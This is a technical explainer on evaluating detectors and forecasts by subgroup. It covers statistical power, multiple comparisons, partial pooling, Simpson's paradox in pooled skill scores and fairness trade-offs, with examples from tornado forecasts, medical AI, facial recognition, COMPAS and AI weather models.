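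Even large evaluations can have few positive cases in each subgroup. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covers 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. For women examined on Siemens machines, sensitivity (H) was 5.7 percentage points lower when AI replaced the second human reader. That group had 35 positive cases, so the difference was two detected cancers.

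Before splitting the results, an analyst can estimate how many events a useful comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference between true hit probabilities H₁ and H₂ significant at the 5% level, each group needs about

m = 7.84 × [H₁(1 − H₁) + H₂(1 − H₂)] / (H₁ − H₂)²

Distinguishing a hit probability of 0.55 from one of 0.65 takes about 370 events in each group. With only 14 events per group, the number in Finley's April data, a test can reliably detect only gaps of nearly 0.5 or more.

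Combining characteristics, such as age with sex and ethnicity, reduces the number of events in each subgroup especially quickly. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that statistical power fell sharply as its patient groups became more specific. In simulations, its test was also poorly calibrated for very small groups, so a significant result in one could not be trusted on its own. The paper suggests larger samples, shrinkage or calibration by bootstrap.

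### Testing many subgroups

If an analyst tests 20 subgroups at the 5% level and none really differs, on average one will appear to. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The 29 comparisons of sensitivity in the breast-screening evaluation would produce about 1.5 false findings on average if human and AI readers were equally sensitive in every group. This average holds even though the groups are not independent, since each woman belongs to several of them.

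The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Finley's four periods form six pairs, so the threshold for each pair is p = 0.05/6 = 0.0083. The largest gap in H is between April, with 11 hits in 14 events, and the 16-hour forecasts, with 3 in 10. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.035. This difference is not significant after the correction, though an analyst who reported only this pair would call it significant. For F, three differences are significant after the correction if the cases are independent: those between March and April, between March and the May afternoons, and between the two sets of May forecasts.

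*A data pipeline for secure extraction and sharing* applies the same correction to kappa. It compares two programs that assign patients' addresses to census areas, with separate kappas for urban and rural addresses, for each level of deprivation and for each calendar year.

The correction makes the significance level stricter, so the tests miss more real differences. One remedy is to make fewer comparisons. An analyst can start with a single test across all subgroups, as for Finley's four periods, and compare pairs only if that test is significant or if there was already a reason to expect a particular gap.

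### Significant in one group but not in another

The interval for Finley's HSS excludes zero in March and includes it for the 16-hour forecasts in May. Someone might conclude that he had skill in March and not on the May mornings. But the scores are 0.19 and 0.17, practically the same. Testing each group against zero doesn't test whether the groups differ from each other. The analyst should test the difference directly:

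z = (score₁ − score₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

SE is each score's standard error, and the groups must be independent. The difference here is 0.03 with a standard error of 0.12, so z is 0.2, far below the 1.96 needed for significance. With so few events, the May interval is also a poor test of whether the score differs from chance. Finley's 22 alarms, placed at random, would have caught three or more of the ten tornado cases less than 1% of the time.

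The same issue arose in two studies of a facial-recognition system that alerts police when a passer-by resembles someone on a watchlist. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that in both studies the system recognised Black men more often than any other group. University of Cambridge researchers found the difference significant, but the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, did not. According to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, the Cambridge test used 188 actors, and the system recognised about half of those on the watchlist.

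The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used footage of 401 people, most of whom walked past police cameras ten times. At a match threshold of 55, the system recognised them on 89% of their walks. The laboratory compared six groups defined by ethnicity and gender in a single test and obtained p = 0.15.

That result does not contradict the Cambridge finding. The laboratory's figures are 94.3% for Black men, with a standard error of 1.4, and 86.5% for white men, with a standard error of 2.1. The gap is 7.8 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 13 points. The p-value is about 0.002, and it stays below 0.05 after a correction for all 15 pairs. The six-group test was less able to detect this gap because it compared all the groups at once and assumed that results varied equally within each, while those for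 Black men varied much less than the others. The laboratory notes that the groups differed partly because more Black participants attended on the day when recognition was best.

The opposite danger is finding a difference too easily, as the false alerts show. At the same threshold, with a watchlist of 180,000 faces, three people triggered seven false alerts in nearly 4,000 walks. The published averages imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. Six of the seven alerts involved Black participants, who made up 28% of the group. If every walk were an independent trial, the probability of that split arising by chance would be about 0.002. But the independent units here are people, and two of the three people affected would be Black by chance nearly a fifth of the time. The laboratory avoided treating walks as independent by first averaging each person's walks.

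The laboratory then judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55, partly because the differences in false alerts were not significant, although it acknowledged that seven alerts were too few to reveal a difference. At a threshold of 50, ten people produced 21 false alerts. The rate was 1.7% for Black participants and zero for white participants, and the variation between groups was significant. The disparity probably persists at 55, with too few alerts to measure it. Accepting a detector whenever its differences are not significant makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. It is better to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and check whether the interval for the difference excludes anything larger.

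With very large samples, even a small difference can be statistically significant. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. If nearly all the posts had human authors, these rates are false-alarm probabilities. After adjustment for features of the text, posts from the autism forums had 25% higher odds of being flagged (p = 0.001).

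Length could have produced the difference, because the detector flagged short posts more often and posts from the autism forums were shorter. Chambers and Kelley therefore dropped posts under 300 words and cut each of the remaining 33,216 to exactly that length. The false-alarm rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, so length does not explain the gap. The remaining gap is about five extra false alarms per thousand posts, and how serious that is depends on what happens to a flagged writer.

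### Partial pooling

An analyst with ten events in a subgroup can publish the subgroup's own H, which is noisy, or the pooled H, which ignores any real difference. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each subgroup's score towards the overall one, and moves it further when the subgroup is small. If the pooled rate has the weight of M events, the estimate is

(a + M × pooled H) / (m + M)

For the 16-hour forecasts, with an assumed M of 20, this gives (3 + 20 × 0.549)/30 = 0.47 instead of 0.30. The value for March changes from 0.46 to 0.51, for April from 0.79 to 0.65, and for the May afternoons from 0.57 to 0.56.

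The choice of M depends on how much the analyst believes the true rates vary. Setting M to 20 events assumes that the true hit probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.11 around 0.55. For the 16-hour forecasts, an M of 10 would give an estimated hit probability of 0.42, and an M of 40 would give 0.50. With many subgroups, an analyst can estimate M from how much the observed rates vary beyond what chance would produce. Finley's four periods suggest an M of about 10, but four groups are too few for a reliable estimate.

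For scores that are not simple shares, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, give a more general form. The subgroup's own score receives the weight

γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

where σ² is the variance of the true scores between subgroups and d is the squared standard error of the subgroup's score. The rest of the weight goes to the value predicted from the other subgroups. If σ² comes from Finley's four Heidke scores, the lowest weight is 0.80, so the scores move only a little. The May afternoons fall from 0.66 to 0.60 and March rises from 0.19 to 0.21. Clustering would make the standard errors larger and the adjustment stronger.

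Kawano and colleagues tested the method on 9,324 benchmark questions for Microsoft's language model phi-4. They estimated accuracy from the results for a tenth of the questions, about 27 for each of 34 task types, and compared the estimates with the full results. When they used only each task type's own questions, the typical error was 0.082. Moving the estimates towards a common average barely reduced the error. It fell to 0.059 when they also used how often earlier models had answered each question correctly and shared information between related task types.

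Partial pooling therefore works best when an analyst knows something about why groups differ. Simple shrinkage towards the overall mean can also do well if the groups are alike. In a simulation of school assessments, *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) reports an average error of 6.8 points for such shrinkage in groups averaging three pupils or fewer, compared with 19.3 for a method that borrowed more selectively. But the simulation placed the true means of those groups near the overall mean, which favours shrinkage.

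Partial pooling has the drawback of making a small group with truly poor results look closer to average. The raw counts should therefore appear beside the adjusted scores, especially when the purpose is to find groups for which a detector performs poorly.

### A worked evaluation: skin-cancer apps

Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, tested four phone apps on 102 photographs of skin lesions, half of them malignant, using laboratory diagnoses as the reference. They fixed the subgroups in advance by dividing the images equally among three ranges of the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from the lightest skin (I) to the darkest (VI). Each subgroup had 17 malignant and 17 benign images.

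They print the four counts for each app overall and the rates for each skin-tone group, from which the group counts follow. For ChatGPT, which then used the older model GPT-4o, they are:

| Skin type | a | b | c | d | H | F | HSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 9 | 2 | 8 | 15 | 0.53 (0.31 to 0.74) | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.34) | 0.41 (0.13 to 0.69) |
| III–IV | 12 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 0.71 (0.47 to 0.87) | 0.24 (0.10 to 0.47) | 0.47 (0.17 to 0.77) |
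| V–VI | 9 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 0.53 (0.31 to 0.74) | 0.24 (0.10 to 0.47) | 0.29 (−0.02 to 0.61) |
| All | 30 | 10 | 21 | 41 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

Half the images in every group are malignant, so the HSS equals H − F and differences in base rate cannot affect the comparison. The HSS intervals treat the numbers of malignant and benign images as fixed, as they were in the study.

Checking the subgroup counts against the totals reveals a misprint for another app, Rash Detector. Its published specificity (1 − F) for skin types I–II is 0.100, which would mean false alarms on 90% of benign lesions. But the app had 42 correct rejections overall, and 12 and 13 of them were in the other two groups. The remaining 17 cover every benign image of skin types I–II, so the specificity should be 1.000. The app therefore raised no false alarms on light skin. Its weakness there was missed cancers, as it found only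 3 of 17.

For ChatGPT, the chi-square statistic is 1.5 for H (p = 0.48) and 1.0 for F (p = 0.61), each on two degrees of freedom. The Fleiss test for equal Heidke scores gives a statistic of 0.7 (p = 0.72). Of the three intervals, only the one for the darkest skin includes zero, but this is not evidence that ChatGPT does worse on dark skin.

It also isn't evidence that ChatGPT does equally well on all skin types. With 17 cancers in each group, a real difference between hit probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 would reach significance in only about a quarter of such studies. Shah and Agarwal had planned for at least 48 malignant images, to estimate sensitivity to within five points with 75% confidence. That number is enough only if sensitivity is about 0.9, and it is the total for all skin-tone groups combined.

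They also tested whether sensitivity differed by skin tone with the four apps combined. The apps found 29, 38 and 28 cancers in the three groups, out of 68 judgements in each, which gives a chi-square of 3.59 and p = 0.17. But the 204 judgements cover only 51 malignant images, and the apps may tend to miss the same ones. If the correlation between apps on the same image were 0.3, the chi-square would fall to about 1.9 and the p-value would rise to 0.39. Adding more apps therefore does little to make up for having so few images. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 0.5 and 0.7 would require about 90 malignant images in each skin-tone group.

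## Subgroups with different base rates

A detector with no skill in any subgroup can still get a good score when an analyst pools the subgroups. Suppose two regions have 1000 cases each, and it rains in 80% of cases in the wet region and 20% in the dry one. A detector signals rain at random, at a rate equal to the frequency of rain in each region.

| | a | b | c | d | HSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
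| Wet region | 640 | 160 | 160 | 40 | 0 |
| Dry region | 40 | 160 | 160 | 640 | 0 |
| Pooled | 680 | 320 | 320 | 680 | 0.36 |

In each region the detector is right 68% of the time, the same as chance, so the Heidke skill score (HSS) is zero. It is also right in 68% of the pooled cases. But it rains in half of those cases and the detector announces rain in half of them, so chance agreement falls to 50% and the HSS is (0.68 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.36. The pooled baseline shuffles alarms across both regions, which moves many rain forecasts from the wet region to the dry one. The detector beats that baseline only because it announces rain more often in the wetter region.

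With s as the base rate and q as the alarm rate, the hits beyond chance in a pooled table are a share a/n − sq of all cases. This share is the sum of two parts:

a/n − sq = (average of the same quantity within subgroups) + (covariance of s and q between subgroups)

In the rain example, the average within the regions is zero and the covariance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the covariance accounts for the whole score. Pooling therefore creates skill only if the base rate and the alarm rate both vary between subgroups and tend to be high in the same subgroups. If alarms are more common where events are rarer, the covariance is negative and pooling hides real skill.

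Differences between Finley's four periods had almost no effect on his pooled score of 0.355, and did not raise it. Scattering his alarms at random within each period would produce 1.76 hits on average, compared with 1.82 if they could land in any period. Differences between districts may have raised the score, but counts by period cannot show whether they did.

### A planet with two islands

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, investigated the problem after conventional scores suggested more skill than they expected from experience. They imagined an ocean planet with two small islands where nobody can forecast the weather. Daily maximum temperature on each island follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is α on island 1 and −α on island 2. The event is a temperature above zero. Each forecast is a random draw from that island's curve, unrelated to what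 happens that day.

The simulation covered 40,000 days for each value of α and pooled the islands. Gilbert's score, also called the equitable threat score, rose steadily from zero as the islands' climates moved apart, as did the Brier skill score and a skill score based on the area under the ROC curve. Gilbert's score can be calculated from the base rates. For forecasts with no information about the day's weather, it is 0.08 when α is 0.5, 0.30 when α is 1 and 0.84 when α is 2.

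The inflation also affects forecasts with real skill. Hamill and Juras point out that it narrows the gap between the scores of good and mediocre forecasts, because both score close to 1 when the climates differ enough. Comparing two detectors on the same pooled cases can therefore also mislead, even though the same climates inflate both scores.

In their second experiment, one island dominates the pooled score. Temperatures on both islands now have a mean of zero, and the event is a temperature above 2. On island 1 the standard deviation is 1 and the forecasts are useless. On island 2 the forecasts have a correlation of 0.9 with the observations, and the standard deviation, β, varies from 1 to 3. A larger β makes the event more common on island 2. These are the values of Gilbert's score, with a plain average added for comparison:

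| β | Base rate, island 2 | Island 1 | Island 2 | Pooled | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 26% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

When β is 1, the event is about equally rare on both islands and the pooled score is close to the average. When β is 3, almost all the events happen on island 2, which supplies more than 99% of the hits, so the useless forecasts on island 1 barely affect the pooled score. (The published table gives island 1's share of the hits as 0.004, but it should be 0.0004 to match the column total.) Pooling would have lowered the score if the good forecasts had been on the island with few events. In Hamill and Juras's experience, pooling overestimates skill more often than it underestimates it.

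They then examined real forecasts of rain and snow for the contiguous United States in January and February from 1979 to 2003. The forecasts were for one to two days ahead on a grid of about 32 km, and the event was more than 5 mm in 24 hours. Gilbert's score was much higher in the south-east and along the west coast than in the northwestern Great Plains, and its map closely resembled that of event frequency. One table for the whole country gave a score of about 0.415. When they divided the grid points into six classes by event frequency, scored each class and took the average weighted by number of grid points, the result was about 0.28. Using more than six classes made little difference.

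Only part of the drop from 0.415 to 0.28 is false skill. The single table gives forecasts credit for reflecting the difference between wet and dry places, as in the first island experiment, but it also gives more weight to wet places, where the score was higher, as in the second. The two published averages do not show how much each effect contributed.

In slides on the same work, Hamill and Juras respond to the objection that the pooled score is correct if the baseline is the combined climate. They say that one can calculate it that way but shouldn't, because the varying climate then acts as a hidden variable and leads to wrong conclusions. The pooled score measures how much the forecasts would help someone who didn't know which places were wet, but few users of a local forecast are in that position.

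### Simpson's paradox

*Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) identifies the problem as an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in pooled data differs from the relationship within each group. E. H. Simpson discussed the conditions for adding contingency tables in 1951. In 1954 William Cochran warned that combining tables is legitimate only if the probability of the event can be assumed to be the same in all of them. Following Cochran's rule avoids false skill, but the rule is slightly stricter than necessary, because pooling does not raise the score of a detector with the same alarm rate in every subgroup.

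Pooling can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a second detector predicts rain in half the cases in each region. Its hit probability (H) is 0.54 and its false-alarm probability (F) is 0.34 in the wet region, and they are 0.66 and 0.46 in the dry region. This detector has a little skill, with an HSS of 0.13 both in each region and in the pooled table. The random detector scores zero in each region but 0.36 in the pooled table, so pooling makes it appear far better than the second detector.

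The area under the ROC curve has the same weakness, although within a single group it does not depend on the base rate. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) explains that one detector can have a larger area than another in each of two groups without having a larger area when the groups are pooled. In a simulated example from *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025), points are spread evenly within each half of a map, but one half has more of them. Horizontal position seems to predict where points occur, with an area of 0.67 for the whole map, but the areas within the halves are 0.48 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

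The area is an average over pairs of an event and a non-event, which *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) separates by group:

pooled area = λ × (area within groups) + (1 − λ) × (area between groups)

Here λ is the share of pairs of one event and one non-event in which both cases come from the same group. A detector that uses only the group gives both members of such a pair the same rating, so its area within groups is 0.5. In the rain example λ is 0.32. A detector that rated every wet-region case above every dry-region case would have an area of 0.94 between groups and a pooled area of 0.80.

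Machine-learning models can exploit differences in base rate between subgroups without anyone intending it. In *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026) combined five collections of recordings from 590 speakers, 150 of whom met a criterion for depression. The share who met it ranged from 11% to 52% across the collections. Predicting depression only from which collection a speaker came from gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.697. Based on the same counts, a detector that labelled everyone in the Italian collection, and nobody else, as depressed would have an HSS of 0.29.

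A model could easily learn that shortcut, because a simple classifier identified the collection from the sound with at least 97.5% accuracy. Polak and colleagues compared pooled tests with tests on a collection that the model had not seen in training. With one common type of speech features, the area was 0.206 higher in the pooled test. When they removed speakers so that about 19% of those left in each collection had depression, the gap fell to 0.023. Its interval ran from −0.067 to 0.115, so some of the effect may remain. When they removed a similar number of speakers without changing the share with depression in each collection, the gap was 0.209.

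### Equal detection, unequal scores

Separate tables remove the false skill, but their scores may still not be comparable. Suppose a detector has an H of 0.8 and an F of 0.1 in each of three groups of 1000 cases.

| Base rate | Hits | False alarms | Misses | HSS | False alarm ratio | Gilbert's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 50 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 90 | 20 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
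| 0.01 | 8 | 99 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.06 |

The detector separates events from non-events equally well in all three groups, with a Peirce skill score of 0.70 in each. As in the earlier solar-flare example, the HSS falls as events become rarer, so an analyst should report H and F alongside the HSS for every subgroup.

Gilbert's score falls too, although the JWGFVR guide *Forecast verification* describes it as allowing fairer comparisons between climates. *meval* (2025), a paper on a toolbox for comparing models across patient groups, warns against comparing F1 scores between samples with different base rates.

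Comparisons between rich and poor countries can run into this problem. *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (2025) reports that its rainfall model, Global MetNet, closes the accuracy gap between the Global South and the Global North for rain of 2.4 mm an hour. One of the paper's scores is the critical success index, another name for Gilbert's ratio of verification, which would be 0.73, 0.42 and 0.07 in the table above. If an analyst compares regions on such a score, a difference in how often it rains can open or close a gap without any difference in detection.

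A low base rate can also make good forecasts of rare events look poor. Göber, Wilson and colleagues (2003), in *Fairplay in the verification of operational quantitative precipitation forecasts*, examined eight years of six-hour rainfall forecasts for the United Kingdom. A forecast of slight rain raised the odds of rain from about 1:3 to 2:1, and a forecast of at least 10 mm raised the odds of that much rain from 1:125 to 2:5. Forecasts of heavy rain were therefore wrong more often than right, but they multiplied the odds by 50, compared with 6 for slight rain.

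Göber and colleagues' conclusion that the model had more skill for heavy rain is doubtful. When a detector reports an event as often as it occurs, an alarm multiplies the odds of the event by H/(1 − H) divided by those odds. This factor can therefore grow as the event becomes rarer, even if H falls. It measures how much a user learns from an alarm, not how many events the detector catches. At Eskdalemuir, the Scottish site, the model caught a smaller share of the heavier falls.

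### Which kinds of equality can hold together

When the groups are groups of people, unequal scores raise questions of fairness. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported unequal values of F: among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the false alarm ratios were equal, meaning that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups.

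Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. With r as the false alarm ratio, the formula that links it to the base rate can be written as

F/H = [s/(1 − s)] × [r/(1 − r)]

Unless r is 0 (no false alarms) or 1 (no hits), two groups with the same r but different base rates must have different values of F/H, so they cannot have both the same H and the same F. For example, a detector that catches half the events in each group and never raises a false alarm has the same H, F and r in both groups, whatever their base rates.

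In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of 3,696 black defendants (odds 1.04) and 39% of 2,454 white defendants (odds 0.64) reoffended within two years. At any threshold where the two groups have equal false alarm ratios, F/H must therefore be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Another such threshold could divide the disparity differently between H and F but could not remove it.

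Suppose a high-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, such as an extra year in prison. Chouldechova calculates that, among people who would not reoffend, the average extra penalty differs between the two groups by the fixed penalty multiplied by the difference in F. This gap can exist even when the groups have equal false alarm ratios.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for detectors that give each person a probability instead of a yes or a no. They considered three conditions:

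- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a probability v, a share v turn out to be events.
- Balance for events: the average probability given to events is the same in both groups.
- Balance for non-events: the average probability given to non-events is the same in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the detector predicts perfectly. The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average probability given to events and y the average given to non-events, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average probability in each group equal to its base rate, so s = sx + (1 − s)y, and therefore

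s(1 − x) = (1 − s)y

If x is less than 1, then s/(1 − s) = y/(1 − x) in both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If the base rates differ, x must be 1 and y must be 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions nearly hold, the base rates must be nearly equal or the prediction nearly perfect.

People often misstate these theorems, as Nielsen and Stewart (2024) explain in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*. Calibration requires that, in each group, half the people given a probability of 0.5 be events, and likewise for other probabilities. This is stronger than requiring only that people given the same probability be events equally often in both groups, and the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues covers only the stronger condition. Nielsen and Stewart also replace calibration with a much weaker requirement, that each group's base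 rate lie between the lowest and highest probabilities given to its members. This is compatible with both balance conditions. In one of their examples, the base rates are 1/3 and 2/3, every event receives a probability of 2/3, and every non-event receives 1/3. But everyone given 2/3 is then an event, and no one given 1/3 is, so the probabilities are poor guides to the actual risk.

The HSS does not appear in the theorems. Equal H and F usually give unequal Heidke scores when base rates differ, but not always. With an H of 0.8 and an F of 0.1, for example, the HSS is 0.70 at base rates of both one third and one half. An equal HSS is therefore no evidence that two groups receive equal treatment. An analyst concerned about people who would wrongly trigger an alarm should compare F, and one concerned about undetected events should compare H. The false alarm ratio matters more to someone deciding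 how far to trust an alarm.

### Ways to compare or combine the groups

The simplest remedy is to publish a separate table for each subgroup. Differences between subgroups then can't inflate the scores, and readers can see the results for every subgroup. However, each table contains few events, so its scores are imprecise, and many readers also want a single number.

The table below compares five ways to compute an overall score on three data sets. The first data set comes from the random rain detector. The second comes from a detector with a hit probability of 0.8 and a false-alarm probability of 0.1 in two groups of 1000 cases, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.01. The third consists of Finley's four periods.

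| | Random rain detector | Equal H and F | Finley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled HSS | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Average of subgroup HSS, weighted by cases | 0 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| HSS with alarms shuffled only within subgroups | 0 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Subgroup HSS at the pooled base rate, averaged by cases | 0 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio | 1 | 36 | 41 |

Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each subgroup and averaging the scores in proportion to the number of cases. A no-skill detector then scores zero on average, and no subgroup dominates merely because events are common there. But a small subgroup with an extreme score can distort the average, and HSS is undefined for a subgroup with neither events nor alarms. Base rates also still affect each subgroup's score, which is why the average is only 0.41 for the detector with the same H and F in every subgroup.

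An alternative is to keep the pooled counts but change the baseline, so that chance can move alarms only within a subgroup:

HSS within subgroups = 1 − (total errors) / (sum of the errors expected by chance in each subgroup)

This is also an average of the subgroup scores, weighted by the number of chance errors in each. It is more stable than weighting by cases, because subgroups with few events and alarms get little weight. For the same reason, it does not solve the problem in the second island experiment, where island 2 would still have 90% of the weight when β is 3.

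The choice of weights affects the average skill score even when pooling creates no false skill. Finley's average is 0.40 when weighted by cases and 0.36 when weighted by chance errors, because March, one of his worst periods, has 28% of the cases but 37% of the chance errors. Neither average is the true value. The case-weighted average describes performance in a typical district and period, while the other depends more on the periods with the most alarms and events.

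An analyst can use each subgroup's H and F to calculate the HSS it would have at a shared base rate. At the pooled base rate of 1.8%, the HSS of Finley's tornado forecasts changes from 0.19 to 0.20 for March, from 0.56 to 0.59 for April, from 0.66 to 0.64 for May afternoons and from 0.17 to 0.16 for May mornings. These changes are small, so differences in tornado frequency explain almost none of the variation in HSS between periods.

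The calculation assumes that H and F would stay the same if the base rate changed, which is often untrue when the mix of easy and hard cases changes too. The chosen base rate can also change which detector scores higher. For example, one detector has an H of 0.6 and an F of 0.02, and another has an H of 0.9 and an F of 0.1. At a base rate of one half, the first scores 0.58 and the second 0.80. At a base rate of 1%, the first scores 0.33 and the second 0.14. The analyst should therefore choose and report a base rate that users will actually face.

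**Local percentiles.** When an event is defined as a measured quantity exceeding a limit, the analyst can set the limit separately for each place so that the event is equally common everywhere. Jenkner, Frei and Schwierz (2008), in *Quantile-based short-range QPF evaluation over Switzerland*, did this with six and a half years of daily rainfall forecasts at 859 grid points. They set one limit for the observations and another for the forecasts, each at the same percentile of its own distribution. The model therefore predicted the event as often as it occurred, which makes the Peirce and Heidke scores equal. They reported the difference between the two limits separately, in millimetres, as a measure of how much the model over- or underestimated rainfall.

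Jenkner and colleagues found that the model placed rain much better south of the Alps than north of them, and that successive versions improved. They could conclude this without worrying that one side was wetter. The drawback is that the event is no longer the same amount of rain everywhere. The wettest tenth of days may bring floods in one valley and light showers in another, but a drainage engineer needs to know about a fixed amount. The method also requires a long record, and it cannot be used for an event such as a tornado, which either happens or doesn't.

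**Mantel-Haenszel methods.** In 1959 Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published a way to combine odds ratios from several tables, developed for studies of disease:

combined odds ratio = (sum of ad/n over subgroups) / (sum of bc/n over subgroups)

The random rain detector has a combined odds ratio of 1, meaning no association, while its pooled table gives 4.5. A related test compares the total number of hits with the total expected by chance within the subgroups. For Finley's forecasts, these are 28 and 1.76. Hamill and Juras caution that these tests assume independent cases, whereas forecasts for neighbouring places tend to be wrong together. The combined ratio is also a poor summary when the subgroups' odds ratios differ greatly. Finley's combined ratio of 41, for example, does not describe either the May mornings, where the ratio was 12, or the May afternoons, where it was 361.

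Hamill and Juras advise checking that a forecast with no skill scores zero, whatever method an analyst uses. The analyst can shuffle the detector's answers within each subgroup, calculate the overall score exactly as for the real detector, and average the results over many shuffles. For the rain detector, the pooled HSS would average 0.36 instead of zero, which reveals the problem. For Finley's periods, it would average about −0.001.

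Polak and colleagues used a version of this check on their depression models. They shuffled the labels within each collection, retrained the models and found that pooled tests still gave better results than tests on unseen collections. The difference grew from 0.003 to 0.060 as they added collections with more varied rates of depression. The check finds only false skill that comes from differences between the chosen subgroups. If a wet region contains both rainy mountains and drier valleys, shuffling across the whole region will miss the difference between them, so the check is worth repeating with finer groups.

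### AI weather models by country and income

Most evaluations of AI weather models report an average error over the whole globe. Masi and Balestriero (2025), in *SAFE*, present a software package that splits the errors into 231 countries and territories, 23 world regions, four national income groups, and land and water. They applied it to GraphCast, Keisler, Pangu-Weather, Spherical CNN, FuXi and NeuralGCM. They compared the models' forecasts throughout 2020, for up to ten days ahead, with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The variables were temperature at a height of roughly 1.5 km and geopotential, which describes the large-scale pressure pattern, at about 5.5 km.

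For each group, SAFE calculates the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and reference. It then summarises inequality by the largest difference between any two groups and by the variance across groups. These are the largest differences in temperature error between income groups, in degrees Celsius:

| Model | 12 hours ahead | 2 days | 5 days | 10 days |
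|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| Keisler | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 2.06 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 2.00 |
| Spherical CNN | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 2.12 |
| FuXi | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 1.60 |
| NeuralGCM | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 2.07 |

At 12 hours, four of the models had their largest errors in low-income countries. From two days onwards, every model's errors increased with income, which Masi and Balestriero describe as a bias against high-income countries. At ten days, the largest gap in error between individual countries and territories ranged from 3.9 degrees for FuXi to 5.0 for Spherical CNN. Removing outlying groups changed the patterns little. The models were generally more accurate over land than over water, although by nine days all except Pangu-Weather predicted temperature worse over land.

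Many rich countries lie in the middle latitudes, where temperature varies more from day to day than in the tropics, so the same relative skill produces larger errors. Larger errors in rich countries therefore do not establish that the models have less skill there. Göber and colleagues found a similar pattern between seasons, with both the largest errors and the highest skill in winter. Variability affects the root mean square error much as the base rate affects the HSS.

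In the second island experiment, the correlation between forecasts and observations on island 2 is always 0.9, but the root mean square error triples from 0.45 to 1.34 as β rises from 1 to 3. Over the same range, Gilbert's score for temperatures above 2 rises from 0.42 to 0.53. The score would not change for an event defined by a local percentile. One therefore cannot predict even the direction of a difference in categorical skill from the error alone.

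Other research has found the opposite relationship with income. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026) cites a study by Linsenmeier and Shrader in which temperature forecasts seven days ahead in rich countries were more accurate than forecasts one day ahead in poor ones. It also cites a comparison in which an AI model from the European weather centre ECMWF improved forecasts most in wealthier and more densely populated regions. Differences in the forecasts, the reference and the measure of accuracy could contribute to the disagreement, so SAFE's result does not show that poor countries get better forecasts.

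SAFE's groups could still be useful for categorical scores. An analyst would have to define an event, such as a temperature above the local 95th percentile, then count hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections in each group. SAFE counts a grid cell on a border in every country it touches, so that small islands and states do not disappear from the results. The country tables would therefore not add up to the global one, and an analyst would have to compute a pooled score from the original grid cells.
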